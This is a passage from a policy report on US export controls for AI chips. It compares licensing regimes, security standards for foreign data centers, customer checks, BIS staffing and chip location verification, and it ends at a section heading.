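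Moving a country to a lower tier does not recover chips that have already been delivered. If BIS restricted Malaysia a year after the 20,000 H100s arrived, the buyer would still have all of them. BIS could reduce this risk by approving the order in four batches of 5,000 and inspecting each batch before releasing the next. The buyer would have to wait longer, but a smuggler who diverted the first batch would not receive the other three.

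An expiry date lets BIS reconsider a company's approval without accusing the company of anything. G42's approval, for example, ends in April 2027 unless the company meets BIS's condition. If BIS had given every validated end user a three-year term, it would have had to review SMIC in 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2019. Three-year terms would create uncertainty for companies whose buildings last longer than that, but BIS could reduce it by announcing renewal decisions a year in advance.

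### The draft of early 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered a system that sorted orders mainly by size. The proposal would have required US permission for nearly all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). It kept the diffusion rule's worldwide reach but dropped its three country tiers.

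The draft measured orders in GB300s, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia introduced in 2025. One GB300 counts as roughly two to four H100s, depending on the number format. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes three levels:

- **Up to 1,000 chips:** a faster approval process.
- **Medium-sized installations:** permission from Commerce before applying for the license itself, disclosure of the company's business activities, and possible inspections by American officials.
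- **200,000 chips or more, run by one company in one country:** talks between the two governments on security, and a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure.

Accounts of the smallest level differ slightly. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, based on the same leaks, calls it a limited exemption. Either version would have spared most universities and start-ups a long review.

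It would also have given smugglers an opening. 20,000 H100s have the computing power of 5,000 to 10,000 GB300s, so five to ten front companies could have split an order that size and each stayed below the threshold. Under the diffusion rule, twelve buyers could have split the same order without any license. If the draft required applications for small orders, BIS would at least have had applications to compare.

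The top level of 200,000 GB300s was very high. That many chips would need about 580 megawatts at the power use implied by the Gulf approvals of November 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, compared the threshold with a British company's plan to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips across four sites in the United States and Europe. Few companies would have put that many in one foreign country, though the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE probably would have reached the top level if one company owned its chips.

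The threshold applied to each company, so it did not limit the total number of chips in a country. Five companies with 190,000 chips each could have installed 950,000 in Saudi Arabia without triggering government talks or an investment commitment. A Gulf government that controlled several companies could have split its purchases among them to stay under the threshold.

Reports also differ on whether investment would have been required. Bloomberg, as cited by TrendForce, reported that the United States would have allowed the largest exports only to allies that made strict security promises and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, though the draft set no ratio. A document seen by Reuters listed investment or security guarantees as possible conditions, which would have let a buyer offer just one of them.

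Investment in Texas does nothing to stop a data center in Riyadh from renting chips to a Chinese company. If money could replace security guarantees, the system would have favored rich states over careful ones, and Malaysia could not have competed with Saudi Arabia however well it policed smugglers. The investment requirement might also have faced a legal challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application, though it is debatable whether a required investment is a fee.

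The matching-investment condition can be defended as industrial policy. The United States has limited leverage over where AI companies build, and the condition would have kept some construction at home as foreign clusters grew. Supporters could have argued for it openly on those grounds, published the required ratio, and kept the security review separate.

Commerce said on March 5 that it was still debating new rules. Eight days later it withdrew the draft from review by other agencies. An administration official called the draft and the discussions about it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to spread American AI while protecting national security. Officials never adopted the draft, and the November rule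 listed countries instead of sorting orders by size, as the draft had.

### The order under each system

The diffusion rule would have put all four buyers in the middle tier. Unless it had validated status, each would have needed a license that counted against the destination country's cap. The universal authorization's 7% limit would have required the American company to have the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s worldwide before it could put 20,000 in Malaysia.

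The 2026 draft would reportedly have put all four buyers in the middle level because of the size of the order. Since November 2026, their treatment has depended on their location and identity.

| Buyer of 20,000 H100s | Diffusion rule, without validated status | Draft of early 2026 | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License, using 40% of Malaysia's cap | Permission to apply, then a license | License, no cap |
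| American company in Malaysia | License, using 40% of Malaysia's cap | Permission to apply, then a license | No license, monthly reports |
| Approved company in the UAE | License, using 40% of the UAE's cap | Permission to apply, then a license | No license |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License, using 40% of Saudi Arabia's cap | Permission to apply, then a license | License, no cap |

The remote access control applies to all four buyers. Below the control's threshold, BIS could use only license conditions to restrict rentals to Chinese companies, and those conditions would apply to the Malaysian and Saudi companies but not to the other two buyers.

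Current rules are the most generous to the American company and the approved Emirati one. They may also be more generous than the diffusion rule to the Malaysian and Saudi companies, depending on how BIS handles their applications.

### Proposals for a replacement

Several American AI companies published their preferred changes in early 2025, before BIS dropped the diffusion rule. Their main disagreement was over quantity limits.

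Microsoft wanted to remove the caps for the middle tier and keep the security requirements for data centers. Under that plan, the Malaysian company could have bought either 20,000 or 200,000 chips, as long as its site met the standard. The plan would have guarded well against theft but done little to stop computing power from concentrating in one country. It also suited Microsoft, which was building data centers in many middle-tier countries.

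OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but changing which countries belonged in them. Countries that committed to democratic principles for AI could join the top tier, and countries that had failed to stop controlled chips from reaching China would go in the middle tier. Malaysia would probably have been in the middle tier and Portugal in the top one, which fits the evidence on smuggling better than the original lists did. The Gulf states would have been harder to place, because none is a democracy and no public smuggling case involves them.

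Anthropic defended the rule more strongly. It suggested letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted more money for enforcement and a reduction in the number of chips a buyer could get without a license. That reduction would have made it harder to divide an order among twelve front companies, but more small buyers would have had to apply for licenses.

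Members of Congress have concentrated on China and on American companies. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power over rented chips, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require technical means of checking where exported chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales, and would exempt trusted American companies from license requirements for their own data centers in most other countries. These bills would leave BIS to decide what a Malaysian or Saudi company may buy, and BIS has changed its policy on this several times since 2023.

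Singapore, one of the countries in the middle tier, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If that led to a list of vetted companies, BIS would be giving them the kind of access it gave G42, even though it considers Singapore a diversion risk. A Singaporean company that passed the same checks as an American one would have a good argument for getting that access.

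## What security should a licensed data center have to meet?

Every licensed data center should have to prove that its chips are still there and that it knows who uses them. Defenses against foreign intelligence services cost much more, and only data centers that store unpublished frontier models need them. The United States has written conditions for both kinds of security, but it never enforced the most detailed set and has described those for Gulf buyers only in general terms.

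### What needs protecting

A chip smuggled to Shenzhen adds one chip to China's supply. Renting the same chip to a Chinese company has a similar effect for as long as the contract lasts. Stolen model weights can do far more damage, because the thief gets the result of someone else's chips, data and research by copying a file. The American research organization RAND (2024) points out that the thief then needs only the model's design, which is harder to keep secret, and enough chips to run the model.

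| Threat | Main defenses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or a thief removes chips | Serial-number records, secure shipping, outside counts | The owner shows inspectors replicas |
| A forbidden customer rents chips | Ownership checks, usage records | The customer hides behind a reseller |
| Hackers copy model weights | Separate storage, limits on outgoing data | A state uses an unknown flaw |
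| An employee steals weights | Background checks, approval by two people | A foreign service recruits someone after the check |
| The host government seizes chips or demands access | Agreements between governments, keeping valuable weights elsewhere | The government breaks its promise |

Most data center security is designed to keep outsiders out, which does little against smuggling because the buyer is often the suspect. If the owner of a data center in Johor wants to send its servers to China, the guards will not stop the shipment, because they work for the owner. BIS therefore needs evidence from someone who does not.

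### The conditions BIS wrote in 2024 and 2025

When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, it asked applicants for plans but set no common standard. A company had to describe its guards, cybersecurity, staff access and suppliers, and explain how much computing power each intended use required. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. Its host government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the chips.

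An approved company would have had to accept on-site reviews and report every six months on its chips, its customers and those customers' activities. BIS planned to set any further conditions in a letter to each company. This would have let BIS set stricter conditions for a company in a risky location, but other applicants would not have known what approval required.

BIS (2025) published a common standard three months later, in the diffusion rule. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use, along with nine extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required:

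- no windows in the main server areas, and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response;
- a documented chain of custody for chips in transit, with any theft or loss reported within 30 days;
- no reliance on Chinese companies for advanced chips or networking equipment;
- background checks on anyone who could enter the data center unescorted;
- a count of the company's chips at each site, twice a year.

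Some of the most precise conditions concerned model weights. A company had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave those devices through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to copy the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. For a two-terabyte model, the six-month test works out to about one megabit per second, much slower than a typical home internet connection. Any service with many users would exceed that rate, so almost every commercial connection to the weights would have needed the restriction.

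BIS required companies with the "national" authorization to give it lists of their customers, but exempted those with the "universal" authorization, which came from the United States and its closest partners. BIS presumably trusted Microsoft more than a new company in Riyadh to screen customers. But a Chinese developer can hide behind a front company just as well when it rents from Microsoft.

No data center had to meet this standard. BIS gave companies a year to comply with the core conditions on cybersecurity, buildings and staff, but announced after four months that it would not enforce the rule.

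### What the Gulf approvals require

When Commerce approved sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. It did not say what these were, and US law generally keeps license terms confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two companies face the equivalent of FedRAMP High or something much weaker.

The UAE rule of July 2026 is public, but it selects buyers by name and appears to set no security standard for their data centers. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that Commerce justified the change partly by the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. This government commitment gives little information about how well a particular data center is protected.

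BIS has published more about what it expects from buyers in China. Its January 2026 policy on H200s requires customer screening and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Publishing similar terms for G42 would not reveal trade secrets.

The UAE rule may have weakened the conditions on chips that G42 already had. Under the 2024 program, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a data center from its conditions if the chips later stopped needing a license. The export regulations contain a similar clause for ordinary licenses. If that clause applies to G42's licenses, the November 2025 security terms may have lapsed in July 2026, when G42 no longer needed a license. A separate contract or agreement between the governments could have kept them in force. BIS should say whether the terms still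 apply, because G42's status comes up for review in April 2027.

### G42's separate environment

G42 says it runs controlled American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", separate from its other systems and designed to comply with US export rules. The separation is sensible because if the chips have their own network, staff and access records, an inspector can check that part of the company without examining all of it.

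The arrangement grew out of Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024, which came with a binding security agreement that the companies had discussed with the US and UAE governments. Reuters reported the following month that G42 had agreed to identify the users of Microsoft's technology and to stop Chinese companies from training AI models on it. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London without relying on Emirati courts. It was also considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for chips and model weights.

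When the US and the UAE announced the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centers. An American operator has its own reasons to keep Chinese customers out, since BIS could fine it or cut off its supplies.

A business partner is a weaker supervisor than a regulator. Microsoft has invested in G42, so it would lose money and standing by exposing a serious breach. Microsoft's contract with G42 may also not cover chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia. G42 does not appear to have published an independent audit of the environment. A short public summary by an outside assessor, listing the controls tested and the failures found, would be better evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

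### RAND's five security levels

FedRAMP High was designed for government data, and passing it does not show which attackers a data center could keep away from a frontier model. RAND tried to answer that question by interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding the building, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

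| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a commercial cloud provider's normal protections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, two independent layers of defense |
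| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connection, shielded buildings |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 site must also meet the first three. RAND describes the lists as benchmarks, and a company that follows one could still have a weakness that the list does not cover.

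By this scale, the diffusion rule's conditions look closest to SL3. BIS required dedicated devices and a program to detect disloyal employees, both of which RAND places at that level. It also required limits on outgoing data, but not the hardware enforcement that RAND calls for at SL4. The rule would probably have stopped a criminal gang, but not a determined Chinese intelligence operation, which was one of the main threats BIS had in mind.

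A data center's location also affects how hard it is to reach a given security level. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but it warns that reaching a level is much harder where the local intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. This applies to the UAE, whose government has spied on dissidents and journalists. Emirati agents could approach a technician in Abu Dhabi without crossing a border, and the chairman of G42 is the country's national security adviser.

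### How far do today's data centers fall short?

No public audit measures data centers against RAND's security levels. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that companies do not state their level and that some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. RAND expects a company to have stopped this by SL2.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a nonprofit task force, provides the best recent evidence. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none has reached it yet.

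The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to prepare. To stop such an attacker, a developer would have to train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in smaller enclaves inside that network, each within a single building. Physical limits on outgoing data would make it impractical to steal the weights over the network even if every other defense failed. Employees would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

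Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify the code they run. Chipmakers also do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks. That weakness matters more in a foreign data center, where a hostile owner or government could hold the chips for years. New hardware features take years to develop, so BIS could not add them to existing chips through a license condition.

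SL5 also makes little sense for most of the data centers that need licenses. A Malaysian or Saudi cloud company could not serve its outside customers on a network with no outside connection. If a model needs SL5, its developer should keep the weights out of ordinary foreign data centers. BIS could ban storing such weights as a license condition, which would cost much less than requiring every site to resist the world's best spies.

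Even SL5 protection for weights would leave much of an AI developer's knowledge unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research methods and design know-how, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some insights are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. The 2022 intelligence report about G42 concerned a different kind of know-how, which guards at a data center could not have kept from getting out.

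### Checking customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires data centers to check for Chinese owners behind their customers, but company records can hide those owners.

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Johor for a customer service chatbot. Its registered owner is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where shareholder records are not public. The data center operator can demand the shareholders' names and refuse the contract if it does not get them, but it usually cannot tell whether a named shareholder holds the shares for someone else. It could also check who pays the bills, where the engineers log in from and whether the company has any real customers.

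Resellers make this harder. If the Singapore company rents out the chips again, the operator may never deal with the final user. A contract can require the reseller to identify its customers and keep records, but the operator then depends on the reseller's checks. A stricter license could require the operator's approval for any resale above a certain size.

Knowing what a customer uses the chips for is harder still. The 2024 program asked applicants how much computing power each use would need, which provides a simple test of whether the stated use is plausible. A chatbot for a small company does not need 2,000 H100s, and its workload should rise and fall with the number of people using it. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. An operator can see much of this difference in electricity use and network traffic, without reading the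 customer's data. The test is less reliable for other heavy work, such as generating training data, which can also run day and night.

Better protection for model weights can make monitoring harder. RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing, which encrypts data while chips are using it so that the operator cannot read it. An American developer would want this protection in Abu Dhabi, but it would also prevent the operator from inspecting software run by a Chinese developer using a front company. Licenses should require operators to record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, since encryption does not hide either.

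Operators also have little reason to look hard, because every customer they reject costs them money. BIS can change that by having an auditor repeat the ownership checks on randomly chosen customers. If the auditor easily finds a Chinese parent that the operator missed, BIS could suspend new shipments until the operator has rechecked all its customers.

### What an audit should cover

The diffusion rule's yearly audit would have covered cybersecurity, physical security and related controls. Companies would have counted their own chips, though BIS could have inspected their records and buildings. So a company could have passed its security audit while sending BIS false chip counts.

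The same auditor could check the chips at little extra cost by choosing serial numbers from the suppliers' shipping records and asking to see those servers running. An order of 20,000 H100s fills 2,500 servers. If 25 of them are missing, a random check of 100 servers has about a 64% chance of detecting at least one missing server, and a check of 300 has about a 96% chance. If 250 are missing, even the smaller check is almost certain to detect one, so auditors can catch large-scale diversion without examining every server.

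The operator should not choose its own auditor, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. BIS could assign one from an approved list and bill the operator. Audits should come at short notice, since a company that knows the date can borrow servers from another site to replace missing ones. Yearly audits are too infrequent for a new buyer, so BIS could require a chip count after each delivery until the buyer has a clean record, then switch to yearly audits.

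### Expense and delay

The relative cost of a strict standard depends mostly on the size of the data center. If preparing for and passing a FedRAMP High audit costs $5 million, it would add less than 1% to the cost of a roughly $625 million order of 20,000 H100s, but 40% to a roughly $12.5 million order of 50 servers. A university with 50 servers should therefore have to account for its chips and users, but not pay for the full audit unless it stores controlled weights.

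Delays may be harder to reduce than costs. An operator can change its login system in a few weeks, but it cannot easily move the server hall away from the windows in a finished building. BIS could review the design before construction begins and release chips as each hall passes inspection. For existing sites, it could accept other measures that give the same protection, such as a locked inner room.

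The standard could also slow approvals, because someone has to read the plans. BIS promised to decide complete "universal" applications within 30 days but set no such deadline for the "national" ones, which local companies would have used.

### Sovereignty

Host governments have good reasons to dislike some of these conditions. A Malaysian company would have to tell the US government who its customers are, and some of them might be Malaysian ministries. The company could instead give the full list to a Malaysian regulator and report only the large or suspicious foreign customers to BIS. That would better protect customers' privacy, but BIS would have to trust the regulator to pass on the right names.

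The diffusion rule also barred data centers from giving unescorted access to people who had worked for companies on the Entity List, which includes Huawei. Huawei has employed many engineers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, so the rule could have excluded people who once installed mobile phone masts for the company. Reviewing people individually would be fairer, and operators could still refuse access to anyone with continuing ties to Huawei or the Chinese government.

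BIS also required companies to have procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips. Those procedures might work against a creditor or a criminal gang, but no company in Abu Dhabi can stop the Emirati government from taking over its building. Only the US government can address that risk, by reaching an agreement with the host government or limiting how much computing power goes there.

### Double standards at home

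Export controls set no security standard for American chips used in data centers in the United States. Under the diffusion rule, a company would have needed to meet FedRAMP High to run a validated data center in Warsaw but not to use the same chips in Virginia, a difference Polish officials could reasonably question.

BIS has good reason to ask data centers abroad for more evidence that their chips are still in place than it asks of data centers in the United States, because it has less power to catch or punish a company abroad. A company that ships servers from Virginia to China has to get them past American customs officers, and the police can arrest its managers.

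The argument is much weaker for model weights, because a Chinese hacker can attack a data center in Virginia over the internet as easily as one in Warsaw, and weights stolen from either are equally useful. In May 2025 Anthropic said the security measures it had adopted for Claude Opus 4 were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. Its defenses may have improved since, but a foreign data center that met SL4 would be better protected than Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, was then.

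In the diffusion rule, BIS let validated data centers rent out chips for running models, and said it would prohibit this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing power in the United States. The same principle of equal treatment should apply to frontier weights, with one security standard wherever a developer stores them. Congress would probably have to set that standard for domestic storage, because storing weights in the United States is not an export.

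## Could the United States enforce such a system?

BIS could probably enforce a licensing system that focused on a few hundred large data centers, but it does not have the staff to review every small order as well. Even at the large sites, its inspectors would need help from outside auditors, suppliers and software that checks where chips are.

### Staff and money

BIS's enforcement side is growing, while its licensing side has shrunk. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, and that its officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The unit had $87 million the year before, according to its head's testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026).

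A separate unit, Export Administration, handles licenses and writes rules. It had 218 positions in 2024, only one more than in 2013, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Over that period, BIS took on the chip controls and broad restrictions on trade with Russia. Nearly a fifth of the unit's staff then left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg investigation.

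| | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement positions | 299 (fiscal 2026) | 247 (2024) |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million (fiscal 2026) | $87 million (fiscal 2025) |
| Licensing and rule-writing staff | About 175, before any new hires | 218 (2024) |
| Officers posted abroad | 25 (2026) | 12 (mid-2025) |
| License applications processed | 30,500 (2025) | Nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) |
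| Average wait | 62 days (2025) | 38 days (fiscal 2023) |

The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget to $301 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officers abroad. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that BIS's budget statement includes nothing to build up licensing. More agents would help BIS investigate chips that have already disappeared, but licensing officers are the ones who can stop a suspicious order before it ships.

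### How much work would the new rules add?

The November 2026 rule would add few applications to BIS's total, but each could take far longer than a routine one, because an officer has to check the data center's owners, customers and power supply.

The number of new applications depends mostly on how many small buyers apply. In the low case below, each of the five countries produces 50 applications a year, the number BIS expected the UAE rule to save. The middle case assumes 250 buyers with four orders each, which seems reasonable because Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects. The high case adds universities, dealers and companies that resell used servers, because BIS removed the exception for small orders. The remote access figures are guesses, since nobody outside the industry knows how many data centers rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The estimates assume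 each application takes five working days of staff time.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country licenses a year | 250 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Remote access licenses a year | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of BIS's 2025 caseload | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Full-time staff needed | 7 | 27 | 91 |
| Share of current licensing and rule-writing staff | 4% | 16% | 52% |

BIS could absorb the low case. The middle case would take about a sixth of the unit's staff, and the high case about half. A worldwide license requirement, as in the diffusion rule or the early 2026 draft, could require even more staff.

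An exception for small orders would therefore reduce BIS's workload more than any other change to the rule. If it removed 2,000 applications from the high case, it would free about 45 people to review large orders. BIS may not know how many people it needs. GAO found in 2025 that the agency had not produced a workforce plan since 2016.

### What slow licensing does

In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren noted that the average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. Most of the increase came before the Trump administration took office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024.

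But the average is a poor measure of how long chip applications wait. It covers only applications BIS has processed, so one that has been pending for a year is left out until BIS acts on it. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters in early 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days. The regulations require BIS to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president.

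The survey probably exaggerates the problem. Industry associations distributed it, and companies with complaints had more reason to answer. Many respondents also sell to China, where a long review is easier to justify. The seven that did not list China as a main market still reported a median of 135 days, more than twice BIS's average, though seven companies are too few to prove much.

Officials and companies disagree about the cause. According to Transport Topics, BIS told its licensing officers in early 2025 to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted for months. Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. When companies complained, he told them to call him. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and blamed the lower number of decisions on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.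 The shutdown and the fall in applications could explain why BIS processed fewer licenses, but not why companies waited months for an answer.

For a buyer who needs chips this year, waiting ten months for a decision is close to a refusal. The first large approvals under the Gulf deals of May 2025 came six months later. In the CSIS survey, 54% of companies said they had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stood, which small exporters can't easily do.

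Delays like these push officials toward exemptions. A partner government that has waited six months complains to the White House, which has little interest in how BIS organizes its reviews. Hiring and training licensing officers takes a year or more, while an exemption resolves the complaint immediately. The UAE got its approved list, and American companies in Southeast Asia got an exemption from the license requirement the day it began.

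However, exemptions for large buyers save BIS very little work. The UAE rule removes 50 applications a year, less than 0.2% of the caseload, though a single one could have covered 35,000 chips. BIS no longer reviews some of the largest orders in the world, but it still reviews individual servers for Malaysian universities. An exemption meant to save time would cover small orders like these and leave the large ones under review.

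The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, introduced in April 2026, would hold BIS to its 90-day licensing deadline and make it publish its processing times every quarter, according to Congress.wiki. Publishing the times would be useful even without the rest of the bill. Without more staff, a hard deadline could lead officers to approve orders they have not checked, or to reject them to clear the queue. The deadline would work better if Kessler also let career staff decide routine cases.

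### How many sites could BIS visit?

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. Officers make pre-license checks to see whether the buyer is genuine and post-shipment verifications to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The total covers every kind of controlled product, and BIS did not report how many checks involved AI chips.

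Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 such officers in mid-2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each averaged roughly 135 checks a year, or one every 1.6 working days. That is enough time to visit an office and look at a machine, but not to choose 300 servers at random in a large data center, have them switched on and match their serial numbers.

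Suppose that a proper count takes two officers one week, or ten working days in total, that officers can spend a fifth of their time on AI chips, and that there are 500 sites to watch in the Gulf and the five newly listed countries.

| Officers abroad | Counts a year | Share of 500 sites | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (mid-2025) | 53 | 11% | 9 years |
| 25 (2026) | 110 | 22% | 4.5 years |
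| 65 (requested) | 286 | 57% | 21 months |

An AI chip loses much of its value in four and a half years, so at the current staffing level many sites would replace their chips before anyone counted them. With 65 officers, BIS could visit the riskiest sites every year and the others less often. Auditors assigned by BIS and paid by the operators could do most of the counting, and the officers could recheck a sample of their counts.

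More visits will not help much if BIS ignores the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checks planned for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open, some years later, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit, and BIS managers learned of this from the auditors.

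According to the same audit, BIS checked about 0.01% of exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024, but most of those 1.8 million exports were not sensitive enough to be worth a visit. The 23 missed checks also covered goods worth only $1.75 million altogether. The lack of follow-up is more worrying. In 13 cases with bad or inconclusive results, BIS staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list that would have drawn attention to their next license applications.

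BIS also has trouble deciding where to look. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia, specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Most did not mention using the agency's guide to choosing targets, and one was unfamiliar with it. Spending on better software would probably find more smugglers than spending the same amount on more visits to badly chosen sites.

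AI servers should be easier to target than most goods, because few companies make the chips and large sites are hard to hide. BIS could start with a list of every shipment of more than 50 servers and compare each shipment with the power supply at its address.

BIS also usually notifies the foreign government or the company before a visit, which gives a dishonest operator time to hide that servers are missing. An agreement that let a local inspector accompany the American officer at a day's notice would help more than several extra officers. But BIS has few people left to negotiate one. Its International Policy Office, which handled export control talks with allies, had no staff when Bloomberg investigated.

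### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Software could test every day whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. The usual proposal relies on the fact that a signal takes time to travel:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new.
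3. The landmark measures how long the round trip took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the landmark:

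maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables do not run straight and equipment adds delay. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is within a certain distance, but a slow reply does not prove that it is farther away. Radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, at almost 300,000 kilometers per second, so a cautious tester would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 kilometers.

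This is precise enough to distinguish chips in Malaysia from chips in China. A landmark in Singapore is close to Johor, in Malaysia, but about 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, China's southernmost province. Even at the higher speed, a reply from Hainan would take more than 13 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is not in China.

Vietnam is harder, because Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. A reply from there would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary delays inside a data center could use up much of that time. Inspectors would have to visit such places more often.

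Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. Honest companies could use it to show where their chips are, but smugglers would not install it. BIS could require it through license conditions.

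The demonstration suggests the basic method works, but it does not show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest operator with thousands of chips. There appears to be no large published trial that does. BIS could measure this cheaply by testing the method for six months at a few American-run data centers in Malaysia, where the bureau would know which flags were wrong.

A chip that never connects to an outside network cannot respond to a location check. A missing response could mean that the chip is broken, in storage, on a secure network or smuggled into China, so someone has to follow up. The checks also depend on keeping each chip's key secret from an owner who can take the hardware apart. Older chips may lack the necessary features.

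Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Johor, the chip will still pass. Location checks can therefore help stop smuggling, but they do nothing to enforce the remote access control.

The landmark server needs to learn only that a particular chip is switched on and how far away it could be, so it does not need to see the customer's data. But customers must trust whoever runs the software, and any program with access to millions of chips would attract hackers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued publicly against building in remote controls.

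Some of this opposition is to a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check does not need one, and Congress could make that clear by prohibiting remote shutdown in the same law. A neutral company could run the landmarks so that Malaysia would not have to report its data centers directly to the US government. The software should also be open to outside inspection.

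The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports without increasing smuggling. The argument seems right for a company in Johor whose main risk is that its servers will be sent to China. But it is less convincing for the Gulf, where the bigger worries are Chinese customers and the concentration of computing power.

### The Chip Security Act

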